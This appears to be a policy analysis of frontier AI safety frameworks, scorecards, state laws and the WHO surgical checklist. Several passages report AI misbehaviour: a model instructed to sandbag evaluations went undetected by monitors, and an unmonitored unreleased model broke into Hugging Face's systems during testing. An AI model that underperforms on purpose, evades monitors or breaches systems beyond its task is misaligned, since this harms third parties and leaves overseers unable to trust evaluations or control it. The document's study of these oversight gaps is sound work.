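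OpenAI's old ratings described risk after safeguards and its new ones describe capability before them, so the same well-protected model could be Medium under the first version and High under the second. Fortune (2025) described the change as a relaxation because OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above Medium and would now consider releasing a High model with appropriate protections. Because the ratings describe different things, the difference is smaller than that comparison suggests.

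Separating the two questions probably makes the judgement more accurate, because a company can test what a model can do without first deciding how well its filters work. But the old definition of Medium gave outsiders a written description of how much danger could remain in a released product. The new rule is easier to pass on this point, because it requires only that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI doesn't state what level of assurance it needs, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

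OpenAI also narrowed the list of risks. The Decoder notes that a capability must now meet all five of OpenAI's criteria before the framework covers it. The risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement qualified. Persuasion did not, and OpenAI now handles it through its rules on political use and its investigations of misuse. The company put sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, in a separate research category. Requiring that a risk be measurable keeps vague items off the list, but also means that a danger nobody can yet measure won't block a release.

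### What an outsider could learn from each version

The four-level scale showed changes in risk ratings below the level that mattered for release. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI rated its Deep research tool Medium for cybersecurity, after rating earlier models Low. Under the second version, both ratings would have been "below High", so an outsider reading only the verdicts would have seen no change.

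System cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models, partly make up for this. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) puts the model below High for AI self-improvement but also gives its score on a test of finding real bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments. Astra scored 78%, clearly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but still under the "indicative threshold" for High. Two months later, OpenAI judged that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached High. Readers had some warning of this from the scores but none from the levels.

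The scores are useful only while the tests stay the same, and the tests often change. OpenAI retired both tests it had used to assess High capability in cybersecurity because models had reached the maximum scores. It also dropped a test of designing DNA sequences. After consulting twenty independent experts, it had set the indicative threshold for that test at a 90% win rate over a standard design tool, and Astra won 11% of the time. OpenAI had a sound reason for dropping the test, which checked designs against another model's predictions rather than laboratory results. But each replacement interrupts the record an outsider would use to track how close models are to a threshold. A coarse scale with stable definitions would survive such changes better.

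### Treating a model as High to be safe

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has had to classify models when the tests were inconclusive. When it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use software by itself, it decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*. It did so without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

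Several later classifications followed the same pattern, though the wording became firmer as evidence accumulated.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's classification |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | First model at this level in cybersecurity | Treated as High in cybersecurity |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release | Critical in cybersecurity "cannot" be ruled out |
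| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Meets Critical in cybersecurity |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Meets Critical in cybersecurity, and High in both biology and AI self-improvement |

Answering yes as a precaution lowers the effective threshold. This is reasonable when the safeguards aren't too burdensome, but it makes the published level harder to interpret. "Treated as High" can describe a model that is well past the threshold or one that OpenAI couldn't confirm had reached it, so anyone later checking the ratings against real incidents would need to know which applied.

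### The evidence that Astra was Critical

The Critical threshold was first used in practice with Astra. A model meets this threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general instruction.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that Astra's preliminary results were too strong to rule out Critical cyber capability. The company tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, after more testing, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical.

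Benchmarks contributed less to this than their scores suggest. ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into attacks, awards partial credit for up to sixteen steps and combines results from five attempts. Astra scored 100% even at its lowest effort setting, so the test could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. Some of that score also came from memory. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then broke in using a different published flaw it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a version from twenty flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

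OpenAI's own experts then ran tests closer to the definition. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

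An outside company, Irregular, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI judged that the Critical threshold had been met, although it could have used these results to argue otherwise. A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and the outside tester had found no success against the best-protected targets. The decision suggests that a developer judging itself will not always read an ambiguous threshold in its own favour.

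OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming that it was Critical and 27 days after first raising the possibility. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out in April 2025 that the company hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. So OpenAI had set the capability threshold well in advance, but it was still developing the safeguards for this level while preparing the model for release. The safeguards were substantial. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI added further filters as a backup. However, *Path to Astra* doesn't give a minimum refusal rate, so an outsider can't tell whether 85% would also have been enough.

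The tests may become less reliable. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on evaluations, OpenAI's monitors did not detect the underperformance. This casts much more doubt on a result below the threshold than on one above it, because a model can hide an ability but can't fake a working attack. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz applies this concern to biology, where the newer models' scores had hardly moved. He doubts that these models deserve a Critical rating in biology but can't confidently rule it out.

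### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*. Outside testers such as Irregular contribute evidence but have no vote. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which works on the assessments, in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

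The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, credits OpenAI with disclosing facts about Astra against its own interest. But it objects that OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, built the scale and did the assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell whether "Critical" corresponds to any level another developer uses. Changing the number of levels wouldn't solve this.

### A break-in before the release gate

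During testing in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company wasn't monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

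This incident is one of the few real outcomes to compare a safety framework against. OpenAI had not yet designated any model Critical, and the High threshold mainly governs what must be in place before release. The harm occurred before release, when the framework required less. OpenAI later tested its production safeguards against the incident and believes they would have prevented it, which suggests that the protections existed but the framework required them too late.

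*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response, which included a two-week pause in some training and a new monitoring rule. The rule covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing a new model with a known one is much easier than deciding whether it could attack "many" hardened systems. When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't. This is a yes/no rule in which doubt counts as a yes, and the pause is short enough that people may follow it.

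OpenAI also promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. It still applied the High and Critical thresholds in its November system card for GPT-6.2.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm" if nobody takes measures to reduce it (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Below each level, the company sets an alert threshold on tests it calls early warning evaluations. Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run these tests often enough to have notice before a model reached the critical level.

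How far below depends on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them. With $T$ as the test score that corresponds to the critical level, $r$ as the expected improvement per month, $t$ as the months between tests and $e$ as an allowance for measurement error, a simple rule for the alert score would be:

$$a = T - rt - e$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that the critical level corresponds to a score of 80, models gain 5 points a month, the company tests every three months and the error allowance is 5 points. The alert should trigger at 60. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, it should trigger at 45, and a company that left it at 60 could get the alert only after a model had passed the critical level. Anthropic ran into this dependence on the rate of progress, $r$, with its own fixed margin.

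The alert threshold adds a third possible answer, "not yet, but perhaps soon", for models close to the critical level. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level, and it responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. OpenAI's old Medium rating gave outsiders similar notice but triggered no preparation.

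Under the first version of its framework, if a model reached the alert before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause development or deployment, or take other steps such as running more precise early warning evaluations. Running a better test after an alert is sensible because the alert is deliberately set low. But it also lets a company under pressure keep testing until it gets a more convenient answer, unless it has chosen the second test in advance.

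Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times. In September 2025 it added a critical level for harmful manipulation, meaning the misuse of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and it developed tests with human participants to measure this. OpenAI had removed persuasion, a closely related risk, from its own framework five months earlier. Google DeepMind (2025) also sharpened the definitions of its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. This could make judgements more accurate, but narrower definitions also let more models stay below the critical levels.

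The newest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, took effect on 17 April. A year after OpenAI cut two of its levels, Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels in certain areas. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers these one of the main improvements, but it finds the new section on governance thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement. According to ConductAtlas's summary of the rules, an internal body must approve a written safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before broad deployment. The new levels give that body more to report but don't change its membership.

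### xAI's numerical limits

xAI followed its draft of February 2025 with a final Risk Management Framework that August. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts xAI among twelve developers whose policies cover both accountability and future updates, and it finds that most such policies compare test results with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The August framework put numbers on how a system behaves instead. To be fit for deployment, a system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the requests it was supposed to refuse, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

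These limits are more exact than anything OpenAI has published about its safeguards, and anyone with the same questions could check them. They are also lenient, because if a system answers 5% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries twenty times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). A developer could pass by training the model to refuse questions like those on the test, with little effect on what a determined attacker could extract. The limit on answers is also the same for every model, so it doesn't become stricter as the answers become more dangerous.

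### Safeguards that depend on competitors

OpenAI's 2025 revision also added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune reported that this could extend even to a model at the Critical level. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

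The argument for such a clause is that if attackers already have free access to an equally capable model, holding back a second one protects few people and leaves defenders with worse tools. Karnofsky suggested an escape clause for similar reasons in 2024. According to ConductAtlas's summary, Google DeepMind makes the related point in its framework that its security measures achieve their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

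A second dangerous model can still add risk, for instance by reaching more users or having weaknesses the first lacks. If several companies adopt similar clauses, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them. The clause also requires OpenAI to judge a rival's model and safeguards, about which it knows much less than about its own. An outsider could easily verify only one of the four conditions, the public acknowledgement.

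The clause therefore makes the rule easier to pass, but makes it more accurate only if OpenAI can estimate the added risk well. The Astra release was not a test of this, because OpenAI justified it by the strength of its own safeguards and did not cite any competitor's actions.

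## Outside grades and legal audits of AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI set their own thresholds and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed them. Research and advocacy groups grade the companies' work on scales with many steps, and several new laws allow a yes/no finding on whether a developer kept the promises in its safety framework.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

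SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, has published some of the most detailed grades. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four areas, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who decides and who checks).

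Each criterion has seven possible scores. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the matter, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment, and 50% for a structured treatment with important gaps. It gets 75% if only minor gaps remain, 90% if the treatment is comprehensive, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. The scores are closer together at both ends because the researchers thought that distinguishing no mention from a passing one needed more precision than judging the middle of the range.

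Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the criteria describe an ideal drawn from industries with decades of experience. Even a framework that combined the best existing passage on every criterion would get only 54%.

The researchers scored only 16 of their 780 judgements (65 criteria for each of twelve companies) at 90% or 100%, and about six in ten at 0% or 10%. The scores therefore distinguish weak frameworks from very weak ones but give little information about what separates a good framework from an excellent one.

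### One criterion from bottom to top

The criterion on external auditors shows how the scale works.

| Score | Developer | What its framework offers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | G42 | Yearly outside audits of whether it follows the framework, plus outside advice on its capability and safeguard assessments |
| 75% | Anthropic | Roughly yearly outside reviews, limited to whether it followed its procedures |
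| 50% | OpenAI | Outside checks of security and safeguards, but not of whether it follows the framework |
| 25% | Cohere | Outside attempts to break into its systems and provoke bad behaviour from its models |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Possible use of outside experts, with no commitment to an independent audit |
| 0% | NVIDIA | Nothing |

A yes/no version would have needed a single threshold, while the graded score shows how the companies fare at all of them. The number of companies that pass depends heavily on the threshold. Eleven of the twelve pass if any mention of outsiders is enough, four pass at 50%, and only G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, passes at 90%.

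It also makes some distinctions that are hard to defend. G42's audits would check compliance with its framework, much like the procedural check that Anthropic promises. On the neighbouring criterion for internal audit, SaferAI gave G42 only 25% because checking compliance is different from checking whether the safeguards work. G42's promise to seek outside advice may justify its extra 15 points over Anthropic here, but another assessor could easily have given both companies 75%.

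This criterion makes up 2.5% of the overall score: it is half of the audit score, which is a fifth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. G42's 90% adds 2.25 points to its total, and Google DeepMind's 10% adds 0.25. This two-point difference accounts for about half of the four-point gap between them. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

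One researcher drafted the scores for three of the areas, and a second drafted those for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This probably removed mistakes, but it doesn't measure inter-rater reliability, because the reviewers could already see the first scores. SaferAI publishes its reasons and the quotations behind each score, so an outsider could score the same frameworks independently and compare the results.

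### The same frameworks on a yes/no checklist

SaferAI's published scores also allow a rough test of how much the extra steps contribute. If scores of 50% or more count as yes, lower scores count as no, and all 65 criteria have equal weight, Anthropic gets 29 yeses, OpenAI 23, G42 18, Google DeepMind 14 and Meta 13. At the low end, Magic gets 5, and Naver and Cohere get 4 each.

The order is almost the same as SaferAI's, with a rank correlation of about 0.96, where 1 means the two orders are identical. Reducing each criterion to yes or no loses information, as MacCallum and colleagues' formula predicts, but adding up the 65 answers recovers much of it, because the total is itself a graded score.

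This test favors the checklist more than a real one would. The yes/no answers come from judges who had already thought about seven levels, and people answering yes/no questions from the start might have drawn the line elsewhere. The test also covers only the ranking, and a company can still use the individual graded scores to see which of its promises are nearly adequate and which are missing.

Neither version contains a must-pass item, a weakness that changing the number of steps would not fix. xAI, for example, scored 0% on measures to protect its models from theft and still tied with NVIDIA at 16% overall, ahead of three companies.

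### Scoring documents

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded only published frameworks, not system cards, research papers or internal practice. A company with careful staff may therefore score below a less careful one that published a more thorough framework.

They also graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company can score well for defining a capability threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model. For example, on the criterion for how often companies repeat their capability evaluations, Anthropic received 100%, the only perfect score in the study. Naver, a South Korean internet company, received 90%, although it promised to test every three months and Anthropic had by then moved to every six. Anthropic scored higher because it tied its tests to both the calendar and the computing power used in training, as SaferAI wanted.

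Scores like these are easy to game. A developer could score three times the median by copying the best passages from its rivals' frameworks, without changing anything its staff do. Companies can also make promises more easily when they are unlikely to have to keep them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI regards as leading in capability. The researchers suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that smaller developers may face less pressure to carry out what they write.

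SaferAI's method makes one kind of gaming harder, because it gives "we may" a lower score than "we will". xAI's draft framework of February 2025 promised outside testing of its safeguards. The August version said only that xAI might give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications, and xAI's scores on several criteria fell. Google DeepMind presented its September 2025 revision as a sharpening of its definitions, but SaferAI marked it down for being less precise. The earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, and the new one referred to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Both versions would have received a yes on a checklist that required only that the framework have a threshold for AI research.

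### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The summer edition, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and preparation for extreme risks. The indicators include benchmark results, lawsuits, treatment of whistleblowers and military contracts.

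Seven reviewers, six of them academics, read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
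| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) |

The winter figures come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). On this scale 4.0 is an A, 2.3 a C+ and 2.0 a C, and a company has to reach the full value to get the grade. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 and its grade dropped from C+ to C, while Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much without changing its grade. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B-. Letter grades therefore have, at every boundary, the same sharp jump that people dislike in a yes/no criterion. The institute seems to have made an error at one of these boundaries, because its summer report lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in the table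 and a C+ in the text.

The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a difference of 0.03 means anything. The published comments show that the reviewers sometimes disagreed about basic questions. For example, when companies disclose almost nothing about whistleblowing, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that no retaliation had been reported either.

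Changes in grades over time are also hard to interpret. The summer edition added two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, and the panel gained a member. xAI's large drop came in the first edition for which it didn't answer the institute's survey. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company's grade depends partly on whether it cooperates with the people who grade it.

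According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, several of the reviewers are well known for their concern about advanced AI, and the institute has long campaigned on the subject. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls. A panel with different views might have given every company a higher grade without much changing the ranking, which is what Mistral disputes.

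### Why one overall grade can mislead

Averaging the domains hides the result that the reviewers considered most serious. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for preparing for extreme risks, and the two grades count equally. If the Index required at least a C in every domain, all nine companies would fail, since none scored above a D+ on extreme risks. That rule would convey the reviewers' alarm more clearly than a C+ does, but it would give Anthropic and Mistral the same result.

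Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) anticipated this problem in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. They proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria: credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment of the staff responsible, transparency and external scrutiny. They advised against a single overall grade because a framework that fails on credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it earned an A on everything else. They also warned that graders might struggle to tell the middle grades apart.

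For readers who want one number anyway, they suggested multiplying three categories: effectiveness ($E$), adherence ($A$) and assurance ($S$), each with a weight:

$$(w_1 E) \times (w_2 A) \times (w_3 S)$$

A low score reduces a product much more than it reduces an average. For example, a framework that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher average than one that scores 0.6 on all three (0.63 against 0.60), but a lower product (0.08 against 0.22). The weights don't change how frameworks compare, though, because they multiply every framework's total by the same amount ($w_1 w_2 w_3$). To make effectiveness count for more, the formula would have to raise it to a power.

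Feasibility is an unusual criterion, and SaferAI's criteria have no direct counterpart to it. SaferAI gave Anthropic 50%, the joint highest score, for its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Under the 2024 rubric, graders would also have had to judge whether Anthropic could realistically meet that commitment. This turned out to be the important question when the company withdrew the commitment in February 2026.

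### How far the graders agree

SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard Stein-Perlman (2025) ran on what AI companies do about safety, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each scorecard measures. SaferAI gave Meta 41% on risk modelling, against 13% for Google DeepMind, because Meta's framework describes in detail how its models might contribute to a catastrophe. AI Lab Watch also counted actions outside the framework. In its category for planning how to handle dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind scored 26% and Meta scored zero. The two results are compatible if Meta wrote a slightly better document and Google DeepMind did much more. In any case, SaferAI's one-point difference is too small to support a ranking, since raising Google DeepMind's score for external audits by two steps, from 10% to 50%,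 would close it.

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. He had told readers that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers", which is a sensible way to treat most of these grades.

SaferAI and the summer 2026 Index both grade Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They rank them in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. Two random rankings of five companies would agree at least that closely about 4% of the time. SaferAI's correlation with the winter 2025 Index was lower, at 0.7, because that Index's reviewers had placed Meta just below xAI. Random rankings would agree at least that closely about 12% of the time.

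Even the higher figure is weak confirmation, because the two assessments are not independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's criteria for its domain on safety frameworks and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, though it doesn't reuse SaferAI's scores. It draws on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for another domain. Reviewers who start from the same questions and much of the same evidence should often reach similar answers, including similar mistakes. The frameworks also changed between the two assessments. SaferAI graded Anthropic's policy while it still contained the promise to stop. The Index's reviewers graded it after Anthropic had dropped the promise, and they criticised the company for doing so.

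### Grades and later events

Evidence that the grades predict outcomes would be much better than evidence of agreement, but neither SaferAI's study nor the Index compares its grades with later incidents or with whether companies kept their promises. Stelling and colleagues leave the link between commitments and practice to future work. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) describes the implementation of frameworks as mixed, which is a reason to doubt the link is strong.

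xAI is a discouraging example. It shares the top score of 75% for its promises to report publicly on its risks. Yet in July 2025 it had released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a published summary of a model's tests and limits), although its framework at the time committed it to sharing evaluation results.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 is another example. The summer Index, whose evidence ended on 3 June, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, so a reader who relied on that grade would not have expected the break-in. The Index's written comments were a more useful warning. They criticised OpenAI for finishing outside tests only after a period of broad internal use, and recommended assessing such risks beforehand. The match is loose, though, because the break-in happened during testing rather than ordinary internal use.

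Testing whether the grades predict incidents would be difficult because there are few companies and few serious incidents. With twelve companies, a rank correlation normally has to reach about 0.59 to count as statistically significant. The companies with the best grades also tend to have the most capable models and the most users, so they may have more incidents even if they are more careful. The Index already counts past incidents in its domain on current harms, so a researcher would have to compare its grades only with later incidents.

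eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs, and recommends using them to judge how a supplier is run. Direct tests of models might help to fill the gap. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how leading models behave when they act as autonomous agents, with openly available models doing worst. Comparing such results with the companies' earlier grades would at least show whether better-graded companies build better-behaved models.

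### When the law asks whether a company kept its word

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which became law with the governor's approval in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers,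 starting in 2028.

A finding that a company did or didn't follow its own framework has advantages over a grade. It concerns the company's conduct and can have consequences in court. Because the company is legally bound by the standard it set, a regulator also doesn't need to know how safe AI systems ought to be, which nobody has settled.

The company also chooses the wording of its promises, so it can look more compliant without changing its behavior. Suppose a framework contains 30 firm promises, and each year the company has a 2% chance of breaking each one, independently of the others. Its chance of at least one violation is $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or about 45%. If its lawyers change "will" to "may" in 20 of the promises, only ten remain that it can clearly break, and the chance of a clear violation falls to about 18%.

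SaferAI's grades and compliance findings therefore reward opposite choices, since replacing "will" with "may" lowers the grade but makes a violation less likely. The changes SaferAI recorded at xAI and Google DeepMind were of the kind that make a violation less likely. However, both companies made them in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and there is no direct evidence that they had the law in mind.

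The fines give companies only a weak reason to be vague. For a company just above New York's revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A public finding that it broke its own safety rules could cost it much more through lawsuits and the loss of customers or investors.

Companies can also publish more than one safety document. In December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI graded the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. If a company's legal duties apply only to a narrower compliance document, it can keep its more ambitious promises in another document that regulators won't enforce.

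Some legal requirements are harder for a developer to weaken. State law, rather than the company's framework, sets the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. A developer might dispute whether an event was a critical incident, but it can't extend the deadline.

The European Union also sets a minimum for what companies must promise. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, so an official can object if the framework is too thin as well as if the company breaks it. Deciding whether a framework is too thin requires a judgement of quality much like SaferAI's, and Stelling and colleagues say that their criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions. According to the Future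 of Life Institute, several leading companies published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits.

### Grading how closely the auditor looked

An auditor could find a company "compliant" after a week of reading documents or after a year with access to its systems. Accountants distinguish such cases by offering different levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they do enough work to say that they noticed nothing wrong, while for reasonable assurance they gather enough evidence to state that the accounts are right.

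*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit for AI companies, from audits of limited duration to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. Alaga and colleagues suggest that auditors with access to confidential information interview staff, watch safety tests and then grade a company's safety framework from A to F on each criterion. An audit report could include both the level, which shows how strong the evidence is, and the grades, which rate the company.

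An invented example shows why the level matters. Suppose that one company in five has broken an important promise. A shallow audit catches 30% of such breaches, a deep one catches 90%, and neither raises false alarms. After a clean shallow audit, the chance that the company has broken a promise falls only from 20% to about 15%:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8} \approx 0.15$$

After a deep audit that finds no problems, the figure falls to about 2%. Both companies would receive the same "yes", but a published assurance level would let readers judge how much to rely on it.

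Deeper audits take longer, cost more and depend on the developer's cooperation. They also need auditors who understand both AI and security, and few people do. A law could set a low minimum level for ordinary models and a higher one for models that have crossed a dangerous threshold, so that the cost rises with the risk.

Assurance levels wouldn't fix vague promises. If a company promises only to consider a safeguard "as appropriate", even a perfect auditor can only confirm that it did so. The level also doesn't indicate what the auditor examined. Stelling and colleagues distinguish audits of whether a company followed its procedures, whether its safeguards work and whether it identified the right risks. A very thorough audit of procedures could still miss a safeguard that doesn't work.

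## The surgical safety checklist

The best-known safety checklist in surgery is the World Health Organization's (WHO) Surgical Safety Checklist, introduced in 2008. Because hospitals count deaths and complications, researchers can check whether using a checklist is associated with better results. Nobody has yet done this for assessments of AI companies. Hospitals in several countries also record, yes or no, whether teams use the WHO checklist, and that record is a closer parallel to a judgement about an AI system than the checklist itself.

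### Nineteen items and three pauses

The checklist has 19 items, and the team stops three times to go through them aloud. The first pause, the sign in, comes before the anaesthetic. A nurse and an anaesthetist confirm who the patient is, which operation the patient has agreed to and where the surgeon will cut. They also check that the blood-oxygen monitor works and discuss allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding.

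At the time out, just before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role and confirms the patient and procedure again. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each say what could go wrong. They check that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the right scans are on display. At the sign out, before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no needles, sponges or instruments are missing and that any specimen has the right label. The team also discusses the patient's recovery.

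The checklist could prevent harm by catching omitted steps, such as a forgotten antibiotic. It could also make the team talk, so that a nurse who has heard the surgeon's plan is more willing to speak up when something looks wrong. Reviewers can check medical records to see whether the patient got the antibiotic, but they can't tell from a tick beside "team introductions" whether anyone listened.

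### Eight hospitals, before and after

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals, in cities including Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

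The researchers also recorded whether staff took six basic safety measures for each patient. The share of patients who got all six rose from 34% to 57%. The share who got antibiotics on time rose from 56% to 83%, partly because three hospitals changed where staff gave them.

The results for individual hospitals fit the omitted-steps explanation less well. At one hospital in a high-income country, 94% of patients got all six measures both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The largest fall in complications, from 21.4% to 5.5%, was at a hospital in a poorer country where no patient got all six measures in either period. Staff there improved on antibiotics (from 30% of patients to 96%) and sponge counts (from none to 92%), but they recorded almost no airway assessments, so the combined measure, which required every item, stayed at zero.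 Across the eight hospitals, bigger rises in the share of patients getting all six measures did not go with bigger falls in complications.

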